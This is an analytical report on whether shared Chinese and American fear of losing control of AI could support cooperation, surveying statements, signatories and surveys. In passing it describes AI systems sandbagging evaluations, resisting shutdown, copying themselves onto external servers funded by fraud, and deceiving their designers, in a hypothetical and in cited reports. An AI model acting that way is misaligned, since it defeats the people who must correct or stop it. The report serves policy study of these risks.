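# The case that shared fear of losing control of AI makes China a viable partner

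## The argument and its premises

Some Western researchers and advocates argue that China is a viable partner for the United States in reducing the gravest risks of AI, because Chinese leaders and scientists also fear losing control of it. Their evidence is largely statements by Chinese scientists and officials, including President Xi Jinping, who also heads the Communist Party. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official Chinese and English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), he said that "we must" keep refining "measures to forestall loss of control" and called for AI to stay "always under human control".

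Both lines appear at the top of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. MIRI presents its list of Chinese statements as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", which is a large claim to base on quotations.

Whether China fears losing control of AI matters because of an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears when he talks to people about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Proponents of working with China dispute the claim that China won't slow down. They reason that if Beijing is afraid of the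 same machine, it may be willing to slow down too, or at least to do something useful short of that.

The July speech also shows why the argument needs more evidence than a quotation. A Reuters story, which The Straits Times ran as *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*, described Xi's remarks on AI safety as his clearest to date but gave more space to his bid to challenge American influence over the rules for AI.

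### Loss of control, and the word anquan

Loss of control (in Chinese *shikong*, 失控) means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The term does not cover a chatbot that gives lethal medical advice or a criminal who uses a model to write a virus, because in both cases somebody can still switch the model off.

In one hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) run its data centre. Engineers discover that the agent has deliberately underperformed on tests of its hacking ability, so they order a shutdown. But it has already copied itself onto rented servers in three countries, using untraceable accounts and paying with the proceeds of online fraud, so deleting the original does not stop it. According to MIRI, a Chinese national standards committee known as TC260 took up similar concerns in September 2026, when it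 considered industry reports of models that resist shutdown, deliberately underperform on evaluations and break out of containment.

One reason to expect China and the United States to share a fear of losing control of AI is that copies of a runaway system would not stay in the country that built it. An accident in China could become an emergency in the United States, and vice versa.

Chinese AI policy has used the word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", for years. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She finds Xi's use of *shikong*, "loss of control", newer and more interesting, but she does not think it clear that China's leaders worry about alignment, meaning whether a system's aims match those its makers intended, in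 the way the international AI safety community does. Most Chinese references to "controllable" AI therefore shouldn't count as evidence of a fear of losing control.

*Anquan* (安全) is harder still, because it covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and threats to the state). Xi asked in Shanghai how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English translation is "How to ensure security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a second translation that the newsletter Sinocism edited from a machine draft, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" Neither is wrong, but English readers will probably think of hackers and spies when they read the first, and of malfunctioning machines when they read the second.

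Another passage of the speech loses more in translation. In the Chinese text, China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). In the official English, it "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weighting. The Chinese is therefore better evidence of how high Beijing ranks the danger.

### The five premises

Getting from "Xi has warned of loss of control" to "China is a viable partner" takes five steps, which proponents seldom spell out. The numbering of the steps and the levels of cooperation described later are this report's, not the proponents'. "Party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party together with the government it directs.

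1. Leading Chinese scientists fear loss of control.
2. Their fear reflects the Party-state's view, or shapes it.
3. The Party-state ranks the risk high enough to act on it.
4. Shared fear is enough to make cooperation possible.
5. The two governments can carry the cooperation out.

The first premise is the easiest to check because scientists sign statements and give interviews under their own names. But it concerns only their beliefs, which might have no effect on policy.

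The second premise has two versions: scientists may be saying in public what the leadership already thinks, or they may have persuaded the leadership. Either would support the proponents' case. The case would be weaker if the Party lets a few eminent people talk to foreigners about catastrophe because doing so requires no sacrifice and makes a good impression.

The third premise concerns how high the fear ranks among a government's priorities. A government can sincerely fear something and still put growth or catching up with a rival first. Matt Sheehan judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (August 2024) that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied up with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Similarly, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying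 models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and that leaders' rhetoric has shifted now that those models are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

Premise four links fear to cooperation, but two governments that fear the same technology may each conclude that the safest course is to get it first. Alex Capri, a Singapore-based lecturer quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of what the other will do. The two governments may also disagree about where the danger comes from. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but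 will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

The last premise is that both governments are able to cooperate in practice. Even if their leaders are willing, Washington and Beijing both need officials who understand the subject, a communication channel staffed at all hours, and a way to keep the work going through the next dispute over chips or Taiwan.

If any of the five premises is false, the conclusion is weaker, and modest doubts add up quickly. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 33 per cent confident of all five (0.8⁵). This calculation is a little unfair to the proponents, though, because the argument depends on some premises more than others. If the second is false and the scientists speak only for themselves, the argument loses one source of evidence, but the Party-state's own texts could still show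 that it fears losing control. If the fourth is false, even conclusive proof of that fear would not lead to cooperation.

The conclusion could also be true for reasons largely unrelated to shared fear. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Most of that proposal does not depend on the five premises.

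### Five levels of cooperation

"Partner" is a vague word, so this report uses "viable partner" to mean a government with which the United States could agree on a stated level of cooperation and expect both sides to keep to it. The level has to be named every time because different levels demand very different things.

| Level | What the two governments do | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talking | Officials meet and explain how each side sees the risks | Time and some political cover |
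| 2. Warning of incidents | Each promptly tells the other when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm | Admitting a failure to a rival |
| 3. Sharing safety methods | Experts exchange ways of testing and restraining models | Passing on knowledge that might also help the rival build stronger ones |
| 4. Agreeing limits | Both promise not to build or use certain systems | Giving up something each may want |
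| 5. Verifying limits | Each obtains the means to check that the other keeps its promise | Letting a rival look into laboratories and data centres |

Most rows have an example from the autumn of 2026. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, which are the first two levels. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the third. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as hoping to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

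Later that month Bessent claimed an agreement at the fourth level. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which he said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Without a text there is no exact promise to check, let alone inspectors to check it. So governments need not go through the levels in order, since two leaders can announce a limit before their experts have exchanged any tests.

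China can therefore be a viable partner at one level and not at another. Sheehan calls technical discussions about testing for dangerous abilities "delicate but doable", but in the same article he considers enforceable, mutually binding agreements "probably not possible right now". On his account, China is a viable partner at level three but, for now, not at level five or at any binding version of level four.

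Success at the low levels of the scale is also weak evidence that the top levels are achievable. A government might agree to talk because it gives up little by doing so. It would give up a lot by joining a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), which would need at least level four and almost certainly level five. Some of the disagreement between proponents and doubters seems to be about levels, with proponents citing meetings that have taken place and doubters citing the lack of treaties.

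### The Chinese bodies involved

"China" in these arguments may mean any of several institutions, and they do different jobs.

- The Politburo is the Party's top leadership, about two dozen people under Xi. It holds study sessions on chosen subjects, AI among them, and outsiders see only summaries.
- The State Council is the government's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. In 2025 it issued the national plan to spread AI through the economy, which, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, aims to put AI applications into 90 per cent of large parts of that economy within five years.
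- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and has written many of the binding rules on algorithms and chatbots, the subject of Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China abroad and at the United Nations. It has a Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs, the speaker in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026).
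- The Ministry of Commerce negotiates on trade. Its spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, and its work falls on the security side of *anquan*.

### Proponents and doubters

Besides MIRI, several people in China make some version of the case. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, writes that the "hidden danger of human extinction" grows by the day. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whom MIRI cites, argued in 2025 for rebuilding trust between the two countries to deal with existential risks from AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a grand agreement might be the wrong frame but that there is plenty the two countries can work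 on. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, sees "a growing need" for cooperation, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He wrote in a September 2026 essay that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that America should keep China from getting advanced chips. China's Foreign Ministry answered with the word "fearmongering".

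Arcesati and Lu cautiously doubt that Xi's words show the fear proponents hear in them. Schaefer accepts the concern but thinks a major security incident might make Beijing more secretive rather than lead it to share what happened, as with COVID-19. That possibility bears directly on level two. American politicians are blunter. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing safety rules into law would mean that the United States "will lose the race to China", and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Trump, who later agreed to the dialogue, had dismissed warnings about AI that same month as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

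In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang find that the wider Chinese technical and policy community "is in no way embracing pacing". They describe its mood as scepticism rather than rejection, and report that some influential members have told them of growing concern about frontier risks.

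## What Chinese scientists have said and signed

The best-documented evidence that leading Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings. Four computer scientists convened the first in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Participants have signed a consensus statement at each of the five meetings so far, though these statements do not bind any government.

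### The five statements

The Oxford statement of 2023 is the bluntest about the danger. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, released the English and Chinese texts in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", though they did not explain how this would happen. They asked governments to make developers register powerful models, to monitor large data centres and to set red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

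The Chinese text is stronger in one place. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese version uses "will" instead of "may" (将对全人类构成生存性风险). This difference is weak evidence of a stronger belief, because the translations are not very careful. For example, the London statement of 2026 ends with a warning about "trillions of dollars and millions of lives". The official Chinese version, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命).

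In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants turned the idea of red lines into a list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
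- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Self-copying, power-seeking and deception are the items on the list that bear most directly on loss of control. Together they come close to describing how it would happen, because nobody can reliably switch off a system that copies itself, gathers resources and hides what it is doing. But the list does not explain why a system would do these things. The signatories proposed that developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and that countries should lose access to global markets if their domestic rules failed an international audit.

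By the Venice meeting of September 2024, the emphasis had moved from setting limits to verifying compliance. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories wrote that the science needed to control very advanced AI did not yet exist. They wanted each state to set up an authority that could respond to AI incidents, and they wanted those authorities to agree on a global contingency plan. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories also asked for funding to develop ways for states to verify each other's claims, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. On the scale of cooperation from one to five, the Beijing participants asked for level four (agreeing on limits), and the Venice participants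 asked for the groundwork for level five (verifying them).

In July 2025, the signatories of a statement in Shanghai wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories also cited growing evidence that future systems might deceive people and escape control. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia isn't a neutral observer, as its chief executive signed the statement, but the difference in wording is easy to check.

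The London statement, from April 2026, is mostly about something else. Its subject is people who misuse AI, and the signatories expected that within a year attackers with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. Biological weapons came second. Loss of control (失控 in the Chinese version) appears once, in the last paragraph, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The demands are also much more practical than before. They include:

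- legally binding thresholds that would trigger testing and, where needed, a delay before release;
- identity checks for users of the most dangerous models;
- the sharing of information about cyber threats between the leading AI countries;
- compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The fifth and most recent statement is therefore good evidence of a shared danger but rather weak evidence of a shared fear of losing control of AI, which makes it questionable to cite the series as five warnings about runaway AI. The participants did say that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate, but two governments can both fear terrorists with powerful hacking tools without either believing that an AI could escape its makers. The participants may still fear loss of control as much as ever and have picked the subject on which governments were most likely to act.

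### Who signed

IDAIS publishes the signatories' names and gives posts for most of them. The table counts those with a post at a mainland Chinese institution, plus Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who is listed without a post. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms two of the London signatories.

| Meeting | Mainland signatories | Some of them, with their posts |
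|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 of 19 | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua); Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 of 24 | The same four; Huang Tiejun (chairman, Beijing Academy of AI); Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu AI); Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance) |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 of 31 | Yao; Xue; Zeng; Tang Jie (chief scientist, Zhipu AI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
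| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 of 32 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin; Xue; Zhu Yibo (co-founder, Stepfun); Wei Kai (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) |
| London, 2026 | At least 2 | Yao; Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Venice figure may be one too low. Zhang Ya-Qin is missing from the IDAIS list, but the research organization FAR.AI marks him as a signatory on its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

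The rows from 2023 to 2025 add up to 43 mainland signatures, but only 25 people signed, 11 of them more than once. Some of the 25 are not AI scientists. Xue studies governance, for example, and Tian Suning, who signed in Beijing, is an investor.

The signatories' employers matter more than the number of signatures. Senior people at Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun, which all build large AI models, signed statements supporting limits on what such models may do. Nobody on the first four lists gives a position at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent.

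Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. Two of his research scientists are on the list of signatories, but he is not, and the omission is hard to interpret.

### Open letters and joint papers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking developers to pause work for six months on models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Huang Tiejun signed it, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three Chinese scientists. In mid-2025 Huang credited the letter with delaying GPT-5's release. Logogram calls this implausible because OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime.

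The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months after the pause letter. It is a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Zhang Ya-Qin and Yi Zeng both signed it. Their signatures show how serious they think the danger is but not what form they think it would take, since someone who feared only AI-designed plagues could also have signed.

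In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the most demanding of the letters, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. None of the IDAIS statements goes that far. The closest is the Venice statement, whose signatories wanted an international regime, "in the longer term", to prevent models that could cause a global catastrophe. A scientist could therefore sign every IDAIS statement and still oppose such a ban.

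Joint papers reveal more about what their authors believe, because they have room for an argument. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024 by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and others, describes how control might be lost. An AI system with undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across the world's servers to avoid being shut down. Yao and Zhang have signed no fuller account of the mechanism.

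*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a research agenda, and one section covers how to assess the risk of losing control. The second edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has contributors from Huawei and Ant Group as well as Tsinghua, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Neither company appears on the first four IDAIS lists. But recommending research on a danger takes much less conviction than warning that it is coming, so these names are weaker evidence of shared fear than signatures on a warning would be.

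When the first edition came out, Euronews (2025) quoted Xue Lan comparing AI accidents to nuclear accidents, which rival governments do not want to see in each other's countries. In that remark, he gave a reason rivals might cooperate but did not say how an AI accident would begin.

### Who explains how control would be lost

A scientist who signs a joint text accepts its wording, but other people may have drafted it. An argument in the scientist's own words is better evidence of what they believe, especially if it describes the steps by which humans would lose control.

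Zheng Nanning, who is on none of the four lists, gave the clearest account of how humans could lose control of AI. Zheng is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and spoke at the World AI Conference that July. According to Concordia's summary of the talk, he said that AI is beginning to show a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it runs its own training it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies and countries that hurry AI into use may gain a temporary advantage, but with weaker human oversight. He spent only one slide of a longer talk on this and seems not to have explained why a fast-improving system would resist correction, but he made a causal argument that Western researchers would recognize.

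Yi Zeng comes closer to explaining how people would lose control. In the lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng asks what happens if a self-evolving AI learns "to use human limitations to achieve its goal". On this account, people lose control because the system has found their weaknesses and has a reason to exploit them. Zeng only sketches this explanation, but it relies on more than speed.

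Huang Tiejun has thought about the subject for longer than most, and his views are harder to summarize. In a 2015 article, he expected machines to match or surpass the human brain, partly because they could repeatedly improve themselves and work without rest. He was hopeful about this and imagined humanity merging into the "superbrain", but admitted he might be too optimistic. By 2021, he and six co-authors were writing about the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that equals humans in all areas), which they traced to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness".

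Logogram finds the paper muddled about the mechanism this last phrase suggests. The paper recommends building AI on meta-learning (learning how to learn), which it says should both make models easier to interpret and develop something like human consciousness. Elsewhere, it says consciousness is what allows a machine to evade human control. It also recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then concludes in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult. Huang plainly worries about machines escaping control, but the paper doesn't make clear how he thinks that would happen.

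He has also become less interested in slowing AI development. In the interview where he praised the pause letter, he argued that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. His 2023 signature is therefore a poor guide to whether he would support a pause now.

The most quotable line, and the one most likely to mislead, comes from Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978. He said in a 2022 speech that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave in ways their makers can't predict or explain. That is a real defect, but people can still switch such a network off, so it isn't the loss of control this report is about. Zhang comes closer to that when he argues that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so its makers can't expect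 it to obey them completely. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, and Logogram notes that this gives him an incentive to stress the risks.

Zhou Bowen is best known for the "AI-45° Law", a rule that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, so that a graph of one against the other is a line at 45 degrees. Zhou thinks developers have let safety fall well below that line. The rule doesn't explain how control fails, but his laboratory's work is more specific. With Concordia, it published a framework for managing severe risks, including AI research that runs without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. An accompanying report covers tests of 18 leading models for signs of these and other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Since the laboratory looks for self-replication, it presumably thinks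 it might find some.

That leaves Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the two whose names appear most often in the West. Their remarks in the Oxford release are brief and general. Yao stressed the need to "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI", and Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, but neither proposed a mechanism. Their case rests on what they have signed and co-written, above all the *Science* paper, and on the dialogues they helped start and have kept attending.

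Logogram takes seriously the suspicion that all of this is for show, and thinks that some Chinese experts may talk about AI safety to join a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries". But most of the remarks it collects from Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to audiences in China that nobody promoted abroad, so they were probably not meant to fool foreigners. This argument is weaker for the IDAIS statements, which have English texts and foreign co-signatories and were plainly meant for an international audience.

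The first premise, that leading Chinese scientists fear loss of control, is therefore true as worded. The evidence is strongest for Zheng and Zeng, who give their own reasons, and for Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who have repeatedly signed statements giving other people's reasons. The signatures don't show how many of their colleagues agree, because twenty-five signatories are far too few to represent China's AI researchers as a whole, and the meetings' organizers chose whom to invite.

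## Whether the scientists heard abroad are typical

Western readers who know Chinese AI scientists mainly through international safety dialogues are likely to overestimate how many of them fear losing control of AI. Scientists who have this fear are more likely to take part in the dialogues, which creates selection bias. In the same way, a poll of a congregation on a Sunday morning would overestimate how many people in the town believe in God, even if everyone answered honestly.

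The Chinese scientists heard abroad are probably more worried about losing control of AI than most of their colleagues. It is hard to say how much more, because there seems to be no recent survey of a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers on this.

### How worried scientists become the visible ones

Selection begins with the invitations. An organizer who wants a joint statement on catastrophic risk has little reason to invite a scientist who dismisses the risk. Those invited then decide whether to come, and a worried scientist has more reason than an unconcerned one to give up several days and sign a warning.

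Academics at Chinese state institutions usually need their employer's approval to attend a conference abroad, and must keep their public statements within the Party's limits. Logogram thinks experts generally keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, but have considerable leeway where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Warnings about superintelligence seem to be allowed. In February 2026, the state-run China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, an interview in English in which Yi Zeng explained why safety should be the top priority.

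This step could tilt the sample either way, because the state also suppresses gloomy talk about AI. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that censors have removed articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026) describes similar censorship of posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because the government is promoting AI as a source of economic growth. A scientist who wanted to halt frontier AI altogether might therefore never get to say so abroad, which would make the scientists heard there milder than some of those who aren't.

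Reporters also find it easier to quote academics who speak English. Much of the debate about runaway AI takes place in English, so these academics are more exposed to worries about it than colleagues who don't speak English, and their opinions may be less typical.

Finally, translators and reporters choose whom and what to pass on. Logogram says it picked Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo because they are "among the most vocal on safety issues". This makes sense for studying Chinese fears, but it is a poor way to find out how common those fears are. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, translated a panel discussion from March 2024 whose members had all attended the Beijing dialogue that month. A reader of both the panel and the Beijing statement has heard from some of the same people twice, and may hear from them again in an advocacy report.

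Translation can also suggest a worry that the speakers may not have had. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Western analysts took as a sign of shared concern about catastrophe. China Media Project, a research group, points out that ten of the signatories also contributed to standards for AI *anquan* that put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list of risks.

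### A worked example

Suppose China has 400 senior AI scientists, of whom 40 (10 per cent) are alarmed about losing control of AI. If half of the alarmed scientists reach Western forums but only 2 per cent of the other 360 do, Western audiences hear 20 alarmed scientists and about 7 others. About 74 per cent of the scientists they hear are therefore alarmed.

Nobody in this example has lied or exaggerated. The distortion comes from the ratio between the two chances of being heard, 50 per cent and 2 per cent, which makes an alarmed scientist 25 times as likely to reach a Western audience. In terms of odds:

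odds of alarm among those heard = odds in the whole group × ratio of the chances = (40 ÷ 360) × 25 ≈ 2.8

So Western audiences hear 2.8 alarmed scientists for every one who isn't. A bigger sample would not correct this. If the group were ten times as large and the chances stayed the same, they would hear 272 scientists, and 74 per cent would still be alarmed.

A Western observer in this example sees only that 74 per cent of the scientists heard abroad are worried. The true share depends on how much more likely worried scientists are to be heard than the others. If they are 25 times as likely, the true share is 10 per cent. If they are 5 times as likely, it is about 36 per cent, and if both groups are equally likely to be heard, it is 74 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio for actual Chinese scientists, so even a perfect count of the people who have signed the IDAIS statements couldn't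 show how common their fear is.

However, the 20 worried scientists in the example are worried regardless of how they were selected. The first premise, that leading Chinese scientists fear loss of control, doesn't require them to be a majority.

### What the surveys found

Three surveys come closest to measuring Chinese opinion on extreme risk. Yi Zeng's team conducted two of them. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the first, conducted two years earlier, mainly among students and scholars in AI-related fields. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) reports the second, a poll about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter taken within days of its publication. The third is a student survey by Corvino and Li, reported in *Survey* (2024).

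| Survey and date | Age in December 2026 | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, May–July 2021 | Over 5 years | 1,032 people, 29% of them AI scholars or developers | "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" | 68% yes |
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, to 4 April 2023 | Over 3½ years | 566 people in various fields | Whether to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27% yes; 6% wanted to pause all large models; 31% no; 30% thought a pause wouldn't work |
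| Corvino and Li, 18–20 April 2024 | Over 2½ years | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities | How worried they were that AI machines "could eventually pose a threat to the human race" | 17% worried; 64% not; 19% neutral or unsure |

The 2021 survey is the best evidence that the scientists heard abroad are not unusual. It defined "strong AI" as AI that equals or surpasses humans in every respect. Respondents describing its risks in their own words mentioned uncontrollability most often. Of the respondents with honours from China's main AI and computing bodies, 72 per cent saw an existential risk.

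But only 63 people with such honours took part, so that figure represents about 45 scientists. The team released the questionnaire publicly and shared it among friends on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. Zeng is one of the scientists best known abroad for warning about AI, and Huang Tiejun, who later signed the pause letter, helped the team reach organizations. People who shared their concerns may well have been more likely to answer. The question also did not specify the size of the risk, and 77 per cent of respondents wanted strong AI developed anyway. People in AI fields were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk.

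The pause survey measured support for a policy, so it is a poor measure of fear. Many respondents who didn't back a pause thought it would be ineffective or unrealistic, and they could still have thought AI dangerous. Among people working on large models, 46 per cent opposed a pause, but 81 per cent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. Those percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people.

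In the student survey, by contrast, respondents ranked misaligned AI last among the possible causes of human extinction they were offered, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk came second, after surveillance and loss of privacy. And 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. So even a group with little fear of extinction from AI may favour cooperation, which counts against the view that the case for working with China depends on that fear.

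Corvino and Li recruited through online platforms open only to current students and paid each respondent a small sum, which probably drew in some people with no strong interest in AI risk. But they warn that respondents may have chosen politically safe answers because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. The respondents were also students at two elite universities, not senior scientists.

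Different people answered different questions in 2021 and 2024, so the drop from 68 to 17 per cent doesn't show that Chinese fear collapsed. Wording also complicates comparisons with American students. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but someone can agree with that statement without being personally worried.

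*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a smaller source, compares Germany and China. The Chinese participants gave a risk score of 40 per cent to AI surpassing human intelligence and the maximum of 100 to criminal misuse. Every respondent chose the top of the scale for misuse, which suggests that very few people rated misuse at all.

No newer survey of Chinese views on extreme risk has turned up, and none of these surveys is representative of the country's AI researchers. All of them predate the 2026 incidents in which American laboratories' models broke out of tests and into real systems, so opinion may have changed since.

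Polls of the general public are more recent, but they ask about AI's benefits and appeal rather than loss of control. In KPMG's 2025 survey, reported by The New York Times, 69 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. In a 2026 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents found AI products exciting, compared with 33 per cent in the United States, according to a CNN report that a Bulgarian site carried as *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?* Neither result rules out a fear of losing control, since most of Zeng and Sun's respondents thought strong AI posed an existential risk and most also wanted it built.

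Qian (2026) argues in *Boarding China's Last Bus* that optimism and fear can look identical from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, so what looks like enthusiasm for AI may be fear. That fear is mostly about work, though, rather than losing control of AI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent survey of more than 3,000 internet users in which nearly 80 per cent worried that AI would devalue their professional skills.

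### Chinese experts who play the risk down

Jie Cai, who until recently researched AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua, told the New York Times in September 2026 that most people around him and in the local industry ignore the possibility of AI getting out of control. He said people in the industry think AI is still at a very early stage and focus on opportunity and innovation. A Turkish summary, Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, includes his remarks. This is one man's impression, but because he worked on AI safety, he had some reason to notice which colleagues shared his interest.

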